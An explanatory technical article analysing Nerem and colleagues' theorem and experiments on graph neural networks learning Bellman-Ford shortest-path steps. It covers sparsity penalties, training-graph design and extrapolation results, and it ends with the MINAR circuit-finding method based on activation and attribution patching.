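The bound covers only one step, though, and large graphs can need many. For example, a network with W11 = W12 = 1.0003, w2 = 1 and zero biases has a largest training error of 0.0048, at the labels of 16. If this network runs 199 times on a path of 199 equal edges, each run adds another 0.03% to the distances computed so far, and the final distance is about 3% too long. This error is tolerable here, but it grows with the number of steps.

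### Gradient descent on the same problem

The theorem establishes what a network with low training error must compute, but not whether training will reach a low error. To test whether it does, Nerem and colleagues trained the five-parameter network by gradient descent on the squared error alone, with no sparsity penalty. The products w2·W11 and w2·W12 converged to 1, and w2·b1 + b2 converged to 0. Their description of this experiment mentions two graphs with two edges each, whereas the proof uses four such graphs.

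They tested the network on 200 graphs unlike the training paths: cycles of three and four nodes, complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, and random graphs in which each pair of nodes had a 50% chance of being joined. The average relative error on these graphs fell to 0.0018, or about 0.2%.

The result supports the theorem, but it comes from an easy case, and the only curves shown are from one network. Some starting points can't lead to a solution. If w2 and b2 both start out negative, the outer ReLU's output and slope are both 0 at every node. The gradient of the loss is then 0 for all five parameters, so training doesn't change them.

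### What a spare neuron changes

Training needed no sparsity penalty because the network was too small to compute anything but the step. On the training paths, its output as a function of a has one sloping piece and is constant elsewhere. Two points on the sloping piece determine the whole piece, including at distances far beyond 16.

One more neuron in the aggregation function is enough to break this argument, because the network can then cap its output, much as the earlier example capped its messages at 10. Let each message have two coordinates, ReLU(x(u) + w(u, v)) and ReLU(x(u) + w(u, v) − 16), and let the update function subtract the smallest second coordinate from the smallest first coordinate. Both coordinates grow with the candidate distance, so the same neighbour supplies both minima, and the output is

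d − ReLU(d − 16) = min(d, 16).

No label in the training set is above 16, so this network fits all eight graphs perfectly. Zero training error no longer limits the error outside the training set.

More training graphs would not fix this. In any finite training set, the nodes the source has reached have some largest label D, and a network that caps its output at D would fit the whole set. With a few more neurons, the output could also deviate from the correct line between two training distances and return to it afterwards. The one-layer network trained without a penalty has 64 hidden neurons, enough for many such deviations. Its test error was 0.212, more than a hundred times that of the five-parameter network.

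The capped network needs seven non-zero parameters (four in the aggregation function's matrix, the bias of −16, and two in the update function), while the plain step needs only W11, W12 and w2. A loss that penalizes every non-zero parameter would therefore be lower for the plain step, even though both networks fit the data equally well. Nerem and colleagues use such a penalty to extend the result to networks of any width and depth. But a count of non-zero parameters has no useful gradient, and *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a differentiable penalty that also reduces the amount of training data the proof requires.

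## The theorem for deep networks with a sparsity penalty

Theorem 2.3, the main result of Nerem and colleagues, extends the guarantee from the five-parameter network to min-aggregation networks of any width and depth, and to any fixed number of Bellman-Ford steps, provided the network has enough layers to compute them. If the penalized loss on a particular set of small graphs is close enough to its minimum, the network computes those steps on every graph to within a small proportional error.

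### The statement

The network has L layers. In each layer, f_agg and f_up are feedforward networks with m weight matrices each, and biases and a ReLU follow every matrix. The target is Γ^K, that is, K Bellman-Ford steps in a row, where K is at most L. The loss is

loss = (mean absolute error over M nodes) + η · (number of non-zero parameters).

Here M is the number of nodes the source can reach, summed over all training graphs. The penalty η is the amount that each non-zero parameter, weight or bias, adds to the loss. S stands for mL + mK + K, the smallest number of non-zero parameters with which the network can perform the task.

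Suppose the training set contains the graphs described below, labelled with the correct results of K steps, and suppose η is positive but below 1/(2MS). The lowest possible loss is then ηS. Let ε be smaller than η. If the network's loss is within ε of ηS, then at every node v of every graph whose non-negative weights add up to less than β,

(1 − Mε)·d ≤ h(v) ≤ (1 + Mε)·d,

where d is the correct value after K steps and h(v) is the network's output.

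For a network with two layers, two steps and two matrices in each inner network (L = K = m = 2), S is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. If the training set had 50 reachable nodes, η would have to be below 1/(2 · 50 · 10) = 0.001. Since ε is even smaller, Mε is below 0.05, and every output is within 5% of the correct value. Mε is always below 1/(2S).

The width of the network does not appear in these formulas. With 64 features per node after the first layer and 64 neurons in every hidden layer, the two-layer network has 29,441 parameters. If its loss is within ε of the minimum, all but ten of them are exactly zero.

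### The training graphs

| Training graph | Input values | Label that matters | What it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edge of weight 1 | 0, β | 1 at the far node | Every update function depends on its input; edge weights count positively |
| Two edges, of weights 1 and 0 | 0, 1, β | 1 at the far node | Estimates count positively |
| Two-track graph H_K | 0 at the source, β elsewhere | 0 and 1 at the two far nodes | K layers use both the neighbour's features and the edge weight |
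| Paths with K + 1 edges: the first of weight a, one later edge of weight b, the rest 0 | 0, a, then β | a + b at the far node | The sizes of the multipliers |

In the last row, a takes every whole-number value from 0 to 2K, and b is either 0 or 2K + 1. For K = 2 this gives fifteen paths: five where all later weights are 0, five with a weight of 5 on the second edge, and five with a weight of 5 on the third. These paths and the other three graphs form the smallest training set for two steps, which has 18 graphs and 71 reachable nodes, so η has to be below about 0.0007.

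The training set may include other correctly labeled graphs, but every extra node raises M and lowers the permitted penalty. More steps have the same effect. For ten steps, ten layers and two matrices per inner network, the smallest training set has 2,799 reachable nodes and S is 50, so η must be below 0.0000036.

The paths and the two-edge graph start in the state after one step of Bellman-Ford. As with the five-parameter network, fresh graphs alone would barely constrain the weight on the estimate. For example, suppose a two-layer network computes 0.5·x(u) + w(u, v) in its first layer and h(u) + w(u, v) in its second. If β is large, it finds the correct two-step distances on every fresh graph, because halving the source's value of 0 leaves it at 0. But if the network runs again on its own output to compute two more steps, it halves all the distances it has already found. A path that starts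 with the value a at its second node reveals this error, because the network halves a.

### How many weights the algorithm needs

The lowest loss can be at most ηS, because the hand-made Bellman-Ford network fits the data perfectly with S non-zero weights. In each of the K layers that compute a step, f_agg has two non-zero entries in its first matrix and one in each of the others, which makes m + 1. The update function needs one non-zero entry per matrix in all L layers, including those that only copy. The total is mL + K(m + 1), which equals S. In the two-layer example, each layer has three non-zero weights in f_agg and two in f_up. (Ten is also the number of connections in the circuit that He and colleagues later recovered from a trained network.)

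The harder part is proving that no network can fit the training data with fewer nonzero parameters. For this, Nerem and colleagues use one training graph for the update functions and another for the aggregation functions.

The graph with a single edge shows why the update functions need non-zero entries. If f_up is constant in some layer, both nodes have identical features after that layer. Because the graph looks the same from either end, no later layer can make the features differ, and the network gives the same output for both nodes. The correct outputs are 0 and 1, so the two errors add up to at least 1 whatever the common output is. To avoid this, every update function must depend on its input. Each of its m matrices must therefore have at least one non-zero entry, since a matrix of zeros would remove any dependence on the input. The L layers together need at least mL such entries.

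For the aggregation functions, the proof uses a graph with two parallel tracks. This is H_K for K = 2, with v0 as the source:

```
v0 ---0--- v1 ---0--- v2
   \     /    \     /
    \   /      \   /
      X          X         every diagonal edge has weight 1
    /   \      /   \
   /     \    /     \
u0 ---0--- u1 ---0--- u2
```

Staying on a track costs nothing and changing tracks costs 1. The Bellman-Ford steps give these values:

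| | v0 | v1 | v2 | u0 | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | β | β | β | β | β |
| After step 1 | 0 | 0 | β | β | 1 | β |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nodes v2 and u2 start with the same value and have the same neighbours, v1 and u1. They differ only in their edge weights. The edge from v2 to v1 has weight 0 and the edge from v2 to u1 has weight 1, with these weights swapped for u2.

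A layer whose aggregation function ignores edge weights gives v2 and u2 the same messages, because they have the same neighbours. A layer whose aggregation function uses only the weights also gives them the same messages, because each node has edges of weight 0 and 1 and a self-loop of weight 0. Neither layer can therefore separate v2 from u2 if the two nodes had equal features before it.

A layer that uses both kinds of information can separate v2 from u2, but only if v1 and u1 already differ. At the start, v0 and u0 are the only pair that differs. One such layer can separate v1 from u1, and a second can then separate v2 from u2. By the same argument, separating the last pair in the longer graph H_K takes at least K such layers.

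Each of these layers needs at least two non-zero entries in the first matrix of f_agg, because the neighbour's features and the edge weight enter through different columns, and at least one in every other matrix of f_agg. That is at least m + 1 non-zero entries for each of K layers. With the mL entries in the update functions, the minimum is again S. It also follows that a network with fewer than K layers can't fit H_K.

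### Why fewer weights cost more than they save

A network with fewer than S non-zero parameters must fail on the single edge or on H_K. In either case, the errors at two nodes add up to at least 1, so the mean error is at least 1/M. The limit on η ensures that the smaller sparsity penalty doesn't make up for this error. The penalty for all S weights is less than 1/(2M), and ε is smaller than the penalty for a single weight, so ηS + ε is below 1/M.

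With M = 50, S = 10 and η = 0.0009, the hand-made network has a loss of 0.009. Removing weights can reduce the loss by at most 0.009, but failing on one of those graphs adds at least 0.02. An eleventh weight adds 0.0009, which is more than the permitted distance ε from the minimum. A network within that distance therefore has exactly ten non-zero parameters.

The argument would fail with a penalty of 0.03, because one weight would then add more to the loss than an error of 1 at a single node, and the network might have a lower loss if it got some node wrong. Within the theorem's limit, the penalty is so weak that it only affects the choice among networks that fit the data closely.

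If the network has exactly S non-zero parameters, their positions are also forced. All of them are in the matrices, so every bias is zero. The matrix after the first matrix of f_agg has only one non-zero entry, so it can use only one neuron. The two non-zero entries in the first matrix must therefore be in the same row, which adds their inputs together. In the K layers that compute a step, f_up must use the combined message, not the node's old features, because a layer that didn't use its messages could not separate the tracks.

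### The chain of scalar updates

A network this sparse has at most one number per node that isn't always zero. Most of its weights must also be positive. After the first matrix of f_agg, the computation is a single sequence of multiplications with a ReLU after each one, so a negative weight would turn every input into zero.

The two weights in the first matrix need a separate argument because their contributions are added. On the graph with edges of weight 1 and 0, the far node receives messages only over edges of weight 0, one of which is its self-loop, so the messages depend only on the estimates. If the weight on the estimate were negative or zero, the far node would get the value 0 instead of the correct value 1. It would keep the value 0 in every later layer, because its message to itself would be 0 and no message can be smaller. On the single edge, a negative weight on the edge length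 would reduce the source's message to 0, with the same result.

After these eliminations, Nerem and colleagues can write the k-th layer that computes a step, together with any copying layers next to it, as

h_k(v) = μ_k · min over u in N(v) of [ h_{k−1}(u) + ν_k · w(u, v) ].

Only two positive numbers per step remain. ν_k sets how heavily the layer weights edge length relative to the estimates, and μ_k rescales the result.

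Applying this formula K times gives the network's output on any graph. It considers every walk of K edges that ends at v, where a self-loop counts as an edge of weight zero, and outputs the smallest value of

A·x(start) + B_1·w_1 + … + B_K·w_K.

In this expression, w_k is the weight of the edge that the walk crosses in step k, A is the product of all the μ's, and B_k is ν_k times the product of μ_k through μ_K. If A and every B_k equal 1, the expression equals Γ^K.

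The individual μ's can differ from 1. The two-layer network from earlier, which computed 0.5·x(u) + 0.5·w(u, v) and then 2·h(u) + w(u, v), has μ_1 = 0.5, ν_1 = 1, μ_2 = 2 and ν_2 = 0.5. This gives A = 0.5 · 2 = 1, B_1 = 1 · 0.5 · 2 = 1 and B_2 = 0.5 · 2 = 1.

The training paths determine A and each B_k separately. Each path has K + 1 edges, and the node one edge from the source starts with the value a. This value must advance one edge per layer to reach the far node in K layers, so the network can cross edge k + 1 only in layer k. If that edge has weight b, the output is A·a + B_k·b and the label is a + b. Comparing two paths that differ only in a isolates A, and comparing two that differ only in b isolates B_k.

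This works only if the far node's output comes from a, but the network might instead use an unreached node's value in some layer. The proof uses 2K + 1 values of a to handle this possibility. If the value passed on in layer k comes from an unreached node, the final output no longer depends on a. For a fixed b, there is at most one such output per layer, so at most K in total. The labels for different values of a are at least 1 apart, so a network near the minimum can't give two of these graphs the same output. Unreached nodes can therefore determine the output for at most K values of a, which leaves at least K + 1 values for b = 0 and at least K + 1 for b = 2K + 1. These two groups must share a value of a because there are only 2K + 1 values.

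All K positions of the heavy edge are necessary. The main text of the 2025 version includes them all, but the definition in its appendix accidentally omits the paths with b on the second edge. Without those paths, a two-layer network with ten weights could count each edge at five times its weight in the first layer (ν_1 = 5 and all other factors 1) and still fit every remaining training graph exactly. On the four-node graph with edges s–a (4), s–b (1), a–b (2) and a–c (1), it would output 4 for a and 21 for c, whereas two Bellman-Ford steps give 3 and 5.

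### The constant in the error bound

A network within ε of the minimum has exactly S non-zero parameters, so the penalty contributes ηS to its loss and the mean error is at most ε. The errors at all M nodes therefore add up to at most Mε.

The theorem bounds the relative error by Mε in both the main text and the appendix, but the proof in the appendix ends with 2Mε. The factor of 2 arises when the proof compares the outputs on two paths, because it bounds each output's error by Mε and adds the two bounds. But both errors belong to the same sum, which is at most Mε, so the comparison is off by at most Mε and the theorem's bound is correct.

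A closer count tightens the stated error bound. Two paths that differ in b differ by 2K + 1, so each B_k is within Mε/(2K + 1) of 1. Among the K + 1 remaining values of a with b = 0, two are at least K apart, so A is within Mε/K of 1. The length the network computes for every walk is therefore correct to within a factor of 1 ± Mε/K, and the same is true of the shortest walk. For K = 2, this error is half the stated bound.

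The earlier theorem for the five-parameter network also allowed a fixed error that did not shrink with the distance. That error disappears here because the biases are exactly zero. A node at distance 0 has to get an output of exactly 0.

### How much the premises demand

The network must be very close to the global minimum of a loss that counts non-zero parameters. This is the most demanding premise, because the count stays the same until a weight reaches exactly zero and so has no useful gradient. Wittig and colleagues, who include Nerem and Wang, give this as one of the theorem's two main limits, the other being that it covers only Bellman-Ford. In their training runs, Nerem and colleagues replaced the count with an L1 penalty, so the loss they minimized is not the one in the theorem.

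The count also makes the premise stricter than it needs to be. Adding an eleventh weight of 0.000000001 to the hand-made network hardly changes its outputs, but it raises the loss to η above the minimum, so the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network that splits the addition among sixty neurons and gets exactly the right sum.

The minimum over neighbours is part of the architecture, so the theorem does not explain how a network could learn to compare candidates. Nerem and colleagues argue that min-aggregation networks are still a broad class, and such networks do leave a great deal open, such as the cap on the output in the earlier example. But the proof depends on taking the minimum. The arguments about the single edge and the two tracks use only the symmetry of the graphs, so they would also work for a network that adds up its messages. The hand-made solution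 would fail in that network because its ten weights would add up all the candidates, including the unreached ones. The lowest loss would then no longer be ηS, and nobody could tell from the formula how close a trained network was to it.

Choosing the training graphs requires knowing the algorithm. The labels are results of Γ^K, and many of the inputs are intermediate states of Bellman-Ford. Someone who had only road maps and final travel times could not assemble this training set. Without the intermediate states, the network could give wrong results when applied to its own output, as the example with 0.5·x(u) showed.

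The condition on edge weights is mild by comparison. Non-negative weights keep every message positive, so the ReLUs have no effect. The weights must sum to less than β because Γ^K itself stops giving the K-step distances if β is too small. Once the network has the scalar form, it approximates Γ^K for any non-negative inputs, so a user with a larger graph can choose a larger β without retraining.

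The number of steps is a more serious restriction, because the guarantee covers graphs of any size but not paths of any length. A path of 200 nodes can require 199 steps, and training a network for all of them would take at least 199 layers and a training set with about 16 million reachable nodes. Nerem and colleagues suggest running a K-step network repeatedly on its own output, but the guarantee then weakens with every run. The two-step network needs 100 runs for the long path, which raises the bound on the output to (1 + Mε)^100 times the true distance. That is about 131 times the true distance if Mε is 0.05, and about 1% above it if Mε is 0.0001. These are worst cases, but a useful guarantee for long paths needs a training error far below what the theorem requires.

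### A low loss as a certificate

Nerem and colleagues describe a low penalized loss as a certificate that a network will work on graphs of every size. Someone can train the network by any method and then compute the loss to check whether it is low enough. They do not claim that it always will be.

This is possible because the theorem gives the exact value of the minimum. For most neural networks nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so it is hard to tell from a low loss how much better another set of weights could do. For the two-step network, a researcher could make the comparison in a few lines of code by counting the non-zero parameters and measuring the mean error on the 18 training graphs. If the count is ten and the mean error is below some ε smaller than η, the guarantee applies, and no test graphs are needed.

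Gradient descent rarely makes a weight exactly zero, and Nerem and colleagues give no threshold below which they treat a weight as zero. To apply the certificate strictly, a researcher would have to set the small weights to zero and then measure the error again. The guarantee would cover this pruned network, not the original one.

The certificate works in one direction only. A network that fails the test may still compute shortest paths correctly, with more weights than necessary.

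The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a network that passes, because it only describes networks near the minimum. Gradient descent could stop at a network that fits badly, or at one that fits well but uses too many weights. The 2025 version overstates the result when it claims to establish, "both theoretically and empirically", that a network will converge to the correct parameters. The proof doesn't cover convergence, so the only evidence for it comes from experiments, in which networks trained with the L1 penalty got close to the minimum.

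### The preprint and the conference version

The abstract of the 2026 conference version describes the theorem more carefully than the abstract of the 2025 preprint by Nerem and colleagues.

According to the first abstract, a network that minimizes the loss to within ε "implements the BF algorithm with an error of O(ε)", meaning an error of at most a constant times ε. In the second abstract, Nerem and colleagues write that such a network "computes K-step shortest path distances up to error O(ε)". They now use "implements" only for a network that reaches the minimum exactly, and they say it implements K steps of the algorithm rather than the whole algorithm. They also dropped a sentence saying that the networks are guaranteed to extrapolate to arbitrary shortest-path problems of any size.

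The new wording matches the theorem, which bounds the network's outputs. The 2025 proof shows more than the cautious abstract claims, because it also establishes how the network computes those outputs. Even a network that is only near the minimum has exactly S non-zero weights, arranged as one path through each layer, and those weights carry out Γ step by step with constants that are slightly off. This rules out networks that reach nearly correct distances by some other method, which a bound on outputs alone would allow. The dropped sentence did overstate the result, because a network with a fixed number of layers computes only K steps at a time. Neither abstract mentions that the constant in O(ε) includes M, the number of reachable training nodes, which is at least 71 for two steps and 2,799 for ten.

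## What gradient descent finds with and without the penalty

The theorem describes networks close to the minimum of the penalized loss, but it gives no reason to expect training to end there. To test whether it does, Nerem and colleagues trained pairs of min-aggregation networks that differed only in whether the training loss included a sparsity penalty. With the penalty, gradient descent came close to the hand-made Bellman-Ford weights. Without it, the networks were much less accurate on new graphs in most of the tests. The numbers in this section come from the March 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nerem and colleagues still claim that networks trained by gradient descent can minimize the loss and extrapolate.

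### A loss that gradient descent can use

For training, Nerem and colleagues replaced the theorem's count of non-zero parameters (L0) with an L1 penalty, because the count has no useful gradient. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it pushes each weight towards zero at a constant rate. They also replaced the absolute error with the squared error, whose gradient shrinks as the error does, so that training can settle near a solution.

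Like L0, the L1 penalty favours networks with few nonzero weights, even though it measures the size of the weights rather than their number. A calculation for a single layer shows why. Suppose one coordinate of the message multiplies both the estimate and the edge weight by p, and the update function multiplies the smallest message by q. The coordinate then contributes a share c = pq of the correct distance. Its L1 penalty is 2p + q, and the smallest possible penalty for a given c is 2√(2c).

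A single coordinate that supplies the whole distance (c = 1) costs about 2.8. If 64 coordinates supply 1/64 each, the layer computes exactly the same function, but the charge is about 22.6. The charge grows with the square root of the share, so splitting the work always raises it. A penalty on squared weights would have no such effect, because its lowest charge is proportional to c and 64 small shares cost as much as a single large one. (This matters for the comparison networks too. Nerem and colleagues used the optimizer AdamW, which normally shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step. That shrinkage acts much like a squared penalty, so it gives little reason to concentrate the work in one coordinate.)

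Unlike the L0 penalty, which is the same for a weight of 0.99 as for a weight of 1, the L1 penalty is smaller for 0.99, and this affects accuracy. The squared error is almost flat near the correct distances, so reducing the weights slightly below their correct values lowers the L1 penalty by more than it raises the error. The network with the lowest training loss therefore makes every distance a little too short. With the absolute error and a weak enough L1 penalty, the lowest loss would be at exactly the right distances.

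Wittig and colleagues later narrowed the gap between the loss in the theory and the loss in training by proving a guarantee for shortest paths with a differentiable L1 term. For algorithms in general, they use a penalty that avoids the shrinkage. They take an upper bound on how strongly the network's output can react to a change in its input, and penalize only the amount by which it exceeds the corresponding bound for the algorithm. If the network's bound is no higher than the algorithm's, the penalty is zero and doesn't pull the network away from the correct answer.

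### The networks and the test graphs

The main experiment used a two-layer network with two Bellman-Ford steps as the target. The aggregation and update functions had 64 hidden units. The first layer produced eight features per node, and the second produced the single output. In the formula in Nerem and colleagues' appendix, each inner function has only one weight matrix, so an exact solution for two steps needs six non-zero weights, three per layer, instead of the ten in the earlier example with two matrices per function.

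The training set consisted of the graphs that the theorem requires for two steps, plus eight more paths. Four of these had three nodes in the starting state, and four had five nodes in the state after two steps. Nerem and colleagues added the eight paths because training converged more easily with them.

They also trained one-layer and two-layer networks on a single step, using only eight short paths like those used for the five-parameter network. This training set lacks the two-track graph from the proof, so the theorem for deep networks doesn't cover these runs.

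The 200 test graphs were small cycles, complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, and dense random graphs, the same kinds used for the five-parameter network. The error at a node is |1 − d/h|, where d is the correct value and h is the network's output. Dividing by h makes the measure lopsided, since an output of twice the correct value has an error of 0.5 and an output of half the correct value has an error of 1. The paper's formula sums these errors over the nodes of a graph, but the text describes the result as an average, and an average fits the results on larger graphs better.

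| Network | Target | Test error with L1 | Test error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | One step | 0.00008 | 0.212 |
| Two layers | One step | 0.001 | 0.0312 |
| Two layers, eight features between them | Two steps | 0.006 | 0.288 |

If every node had the same error, 0.288 would mean that the outputs were all 40% too long or all 22% too short. Both networks in the one-layer pair had the same training error, so comparing training errors would not have revealed such a difference.

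These averages can't confirm the theorem's bound, which applies to each node separately. On a graph with 200 nodes, an average error of 0.006 could come from one node with an error of 1.2 and 199 nodes with no error.

For their circuit study, He and colleagues repeated the two-step experiment with the penalty, using two weight matrices per inner function. Their network reached a squared training error of 0.0001 and a test error of 0.0578. The test error is almost ten times the 0.006 that Nerem and colleagues report, but the two figures may not be comparable. He and colleagues' formula adds up the errors of all nodes within two edges of the source, which means every node on a complete graph with 200 nodes. They also trained from other random starting points and saw the same behaviour. Nerem and colleagues give one value for each network, with no measure of how much it varies between runs.

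### How the trained weights show the step

Nerem and colleagues tracked the weights during training to see whether the accurate networks had found the sparse solution. They plotted products of matching weights from the aggregation and update functions. Individual weights would be hard to interpret, because doubling one weight in a pair and halving the other doesn't change the network's output.

In a one-layer network, coordinate k of the message has one weight for the neighbour's estimate and one for the edge. The update function has a third weight that multiplies the minimum of that coordinate. Multiplying this third weight by each of the other two gives a node term and an edge term for coordinate k. The message has 64 coordinates, so there are 64 of each. Nerem and colleagues also tracked the biases and the weight that carries the node's old estimate directly into the update function.

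An exact Bellman-Ford step requires one coordinate to have a node term and an edge term both equal to 1, and everything else to be zero. The network trained with the penalty came close to this pattern, with a single node term and a single edge term left, but the network trained without it did not.

The two remaining terms have to belong to the same coordinate because the network takes the minimum of each coordinate separately. If coordinate 1 carried only the estimate and coordinate 2 only the edge weight, each with a term of 1, the network would add the smallest estimate to the smallest edge weight, even if they came from different neighbours. In the four-node graph with edges s–a (4), s–b (1), a–b (2) and a–c (1), the smallest estimate node a receives after step 1 is the source's 0, and the smallest edge weight is the 0 of a's own self-loop. The network would therefore output 0 at a, while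 the algorithm gives 3.

In the two-layer network trained on two steps with the penalty, the terms approached the scaled solution described earlier, in which layer 2 undoes the factor a from layer 1.

| | Node term | Edge term |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | a | a |
| Layer 2 | 1/a | 1 |

The main network had eight features in which to store the intermediate result, and in this solution it needs only one of them.

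The theorem's penalty is the same for every value of a, because the number of non-zero weights does not change, but the L1 penalty varies with a. If we choose the weights that minimize the L1 penalty for each a, it equals 2√(2a) + 2√(1 + 1/a), which is 5.66 at a = 1 and has a minimum of 5.45 at about a = 0.57. So there is no reason to expect a trained network to store its intermediate distances at their true scale.

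In the two-layer network trained on one step, the second layer only has to copy. Its aggregation terms went towards zero, and the weight on the node's old feature went towards 1/a.

When only one coordinate is left, its two terms describe the layer completely, but many non-zero terms do not. The minima in different coordinates may come from different neighbours, and a ReLU may set some of them to zero. The plots for the unpenalized networks therefore show that training did not find the sparse solution, but they do not show what these networks compute. Only the test errors rule out that they compute an exact step.

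Nerem and colleagues also evaluated the theorem's loss on the trained networks and report that the penalized networks came close enough to its minimum for the guarantee to apply. Training rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so this claim makes sense only if weights very close to zero count as zero.

### Larger graphs

A second set of tests used sparse random graphs with 100, 500 and 1,000 nodes. Nerem and colleagues set the edge probability so that nodes had about five neighbours on average at every graph size. They tested each network with one pass and then with three, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. For a network trained on two steps, three passes amount to six Bellman-Ford steps. The table gives the errors for the smallest and largest graphs.

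| Network | L1 penalty | One pass, 100 nodes | One pass, 1,000 nodes | Three passes, 100 nodes | Three passes, 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, eight features | Yes | 0.0036 | 0.0035 | 0.0022 | 0.0041 |
| Two steps, eight features | No | 0.0202 | 0.0183 | 0.0617 | 0.0951 |
| Two steps, one feature | Yes | 0.0173 | 0.0180 | 0.0182 | 0.0199 |
| Two steps, one feature | No | 0.0296 | 0.0308 | 0.0596 | 0.0367 |
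| One step, one layer | Yes | 0.00006 | 0.00006 | 0.00012 | 0.00011 |
| One step, one layer | No | 0.0079 | 0.0071 | 0.0320 | 0.0290 |
| One step, two layers | Yes | 0.0022 | 0.0021 | 0.00133 | 0.00151 |
| One step, two layers | No | 0.0569 | 0.0558 | 0.00965 | 0.00722 |

After one pass, the error hardly depends on graph size, with or without the penalty. The main network's error is about 0.0036 with the penalty and about 0.02 without it.

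This stability is not very impressive, because in a single pass a larger graph is barely a harder test. A two-layer network's output at a node depends only on what lies within two edges of it. In these graphs, that region contains about five neighbours and 20 to 25 nodes beyond them, whether the graph has 100 nodes or 1,000. Even a network with random weights would have roughly the same error at both sizes. The architecture and the choice of test graphs are enough to explain why the error stays flat, so the penalty explains only how low it is.

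The kind of graph affected the error more than its size did. Without the penalty, the main network's error was 0.288 on the first test set and only about 0.02 on the sparse graphs. One possible reason is that a complete graph has many routes to each node, so the shortest one tends to be very short. An error of fixed size, such as one from a bias, is then large relative to the correct distance.

Errors at long distances may be less of a problem. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* showed that feedforward ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. Adding an estimate to an edge weight is also linear, so far outside its training range, a network without the penalty may at worst multiply distances by a slightly wrong constant, and its relative error would level off.

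### Running a network on its own output

Iteration is the harder test, because a network has to process its own errors and paths can be longer in larger graphs. After three passes, the main network's error with the penalty was between 0.0022 and 0.0041, about the same as after one. Without the penalty, the error rose to between 0.06 and 0.095. Nerem and colleagues describe this as a roughly threefold increase, which is right for 100 nodes, but at 1,000 nodes the error grew by a factor of 5.2.

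The theorem's worst-case bound grows with each pass, so the penalized network did better here than the theorem guarantees. Some of its errors may cancel out, for example if layer 1 makes edges slightly too long and layer 2 makes them slightly too short.

The one-layer network with the penalty behaved almost exactly as a network with a single wrong constant would. If each pass multiplies every distance by a number just below 1, a path with three edges has its first edge shortened three times, its second twice and its third once, so the average relative error is twice that of a single pass. The measured error roughly doubled, from 0.00006 to about 0.00012. An L1 penalty that keeps the weights a little too small would produce this pattern, though a constant slightly above 1 would fit about as well.

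The penalty gave the main network and the one-layer network an accuracy that held up under repetition. This account fits the other two networks less well.

The narrow two-step network passes only one feature from layer 1 to layer 2. After one pass on 100 nodes, its error was 0.0173 with the penalty and 0.0296 without, a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.6 for the main network. The difference shrank partly because the penalized network was about five times less accurate than its wider counterpart. With so little room between its layers, the narrow network may have fewer ways to go wrong without a penalty and fewer routes to the sparse solution with one. (On the first test set, the appendix gives this pair errors of 0.006 and 0.288, identical to those of the main pair. Since the two penalized networks differ so much on the sparse graphs, someone probably copied these numbers from the main text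 by mistake.)

The two-layer network trained on a single step is a clearer exception. Without the penalty, its error fell when Nerem and colleagues iterated it, from 0.0569 to 0.00965 on 100 nodes and from 0.0558 to 0.00722 on 1,000. Yet they write in the caption that the error of the unregularized model increases significantly. That is true of the one-layer network and less so of the narrow one, whose error rose by about a fifth at 1,000 nodes.

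An error that occurs mainly at short distances could explain the improvement. Suppose a network computes the step correctly but raises any result below 1 to 1. On a path of three edges of length 0.5, it outputs 1 for the second node after one pass, where the correct value is 0.5, a relative error of 100%. After three passes it outputs 2 for the last node, where the correct value is 1.5, a relative error of about 33%. Whether the trained network did something similar is unknown.

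A low error after several passes does not show that a network has learned the sparse rule. On 1,000 nodes, the unpenalized two-layer network had an error of 0.00722 after three one-step passes. The narrow network with the penalty had a higher error, 0.0199 after three two-step passes, even though its weights are the ones that come close to the Bellman-Ford solution. The comparison is uneven because the narrow network had to complete six steps instead of three.

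## The ten-connection circuit and how training prunes it

Nerem and colleagues could see the Bellman-Ford step in their networks because they knew which weights to multiply together. MINAR (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning), a method from He and colleagues, is designed to find the relevant weights without that knowledge. It adapts circuit-finding tools from language models to graph networks.

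The search treats the trained network as a diagram whose points are neurons and whose connections are the weights between them, not counting biases. The two-layer network trained on two steps has 18,240 connections. Layer 1 has 4,224 in its aggregation function and 4,672 in its update function, and layer 2 has 4,672 in each. MINAR scores every connection by importance, then assembles a circuit from those with high scores.

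### Activation patching

The most direct way to measure a connection's importance is to change the value it carries and see how the output changes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the standard technique, activation patching. A researcher runs the network on a normal input and on a corrupted version of it, then reruns the normal input with one connection's value replaced by its value from the corrupted run. The more this changes the output, the more the connection matters.

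He and colleagues corrupted a graph by setting all its edge weights to zero and swapping the input values, so that the source starts at 1000 and every other node at 0. The nodes and edges stay the same, so every value in the normal run has a counterpart in the corrupted one. For the four-node graph (edges s–a of weight 4, s–b of weight 1, a–b of weight 2 and a–c of weight 1), two Bellman-Ford steps normally give 0, 3, 1 and 5 for s, a, b and c. On the corrupted graph, they give 0 for every node, because each node either starts at 0 or has a neighbour that does.

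Suppose we patch the connection that brings edge weights into layer 2 of the hand-made network. Layer 1 still produces 0, 4, 1 and 1000, but layer 2 now treats every edge as having length zero, so each node takes the smallest value in its neighbourhood. The outputs become 0, 0, 0 and 4. Three of the four have changed, so the connection matters.

Each patch needs its own run of the network. For this small network, 18,240 runs per graph would be slow but feasible. Language models take much more computation to run, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections even in GPT-2 small, although it treats whole groups of neurons as single points.

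### Replacing the patch with a gradient

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. Let z be the value of neuron i in the normal run and z′ its value in the corrupted run, and let W be the weight from neuron i to neuron j. Patching this connection changes the input of neuron j by W(z′ − z). If the loss L responds in a straight line, it changes by

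score = W · (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂(input of j).

For L, He and colleagues use the squared difference between the outputs on the normal and the corrupted graph. Their printed formula leaves out W, as do the versions for language models, where a component's input is the sum of what earlier components send it. The factor is necessary between single neurons, because without it a connection of weight zero could get a high score just for joining two very active neurons.

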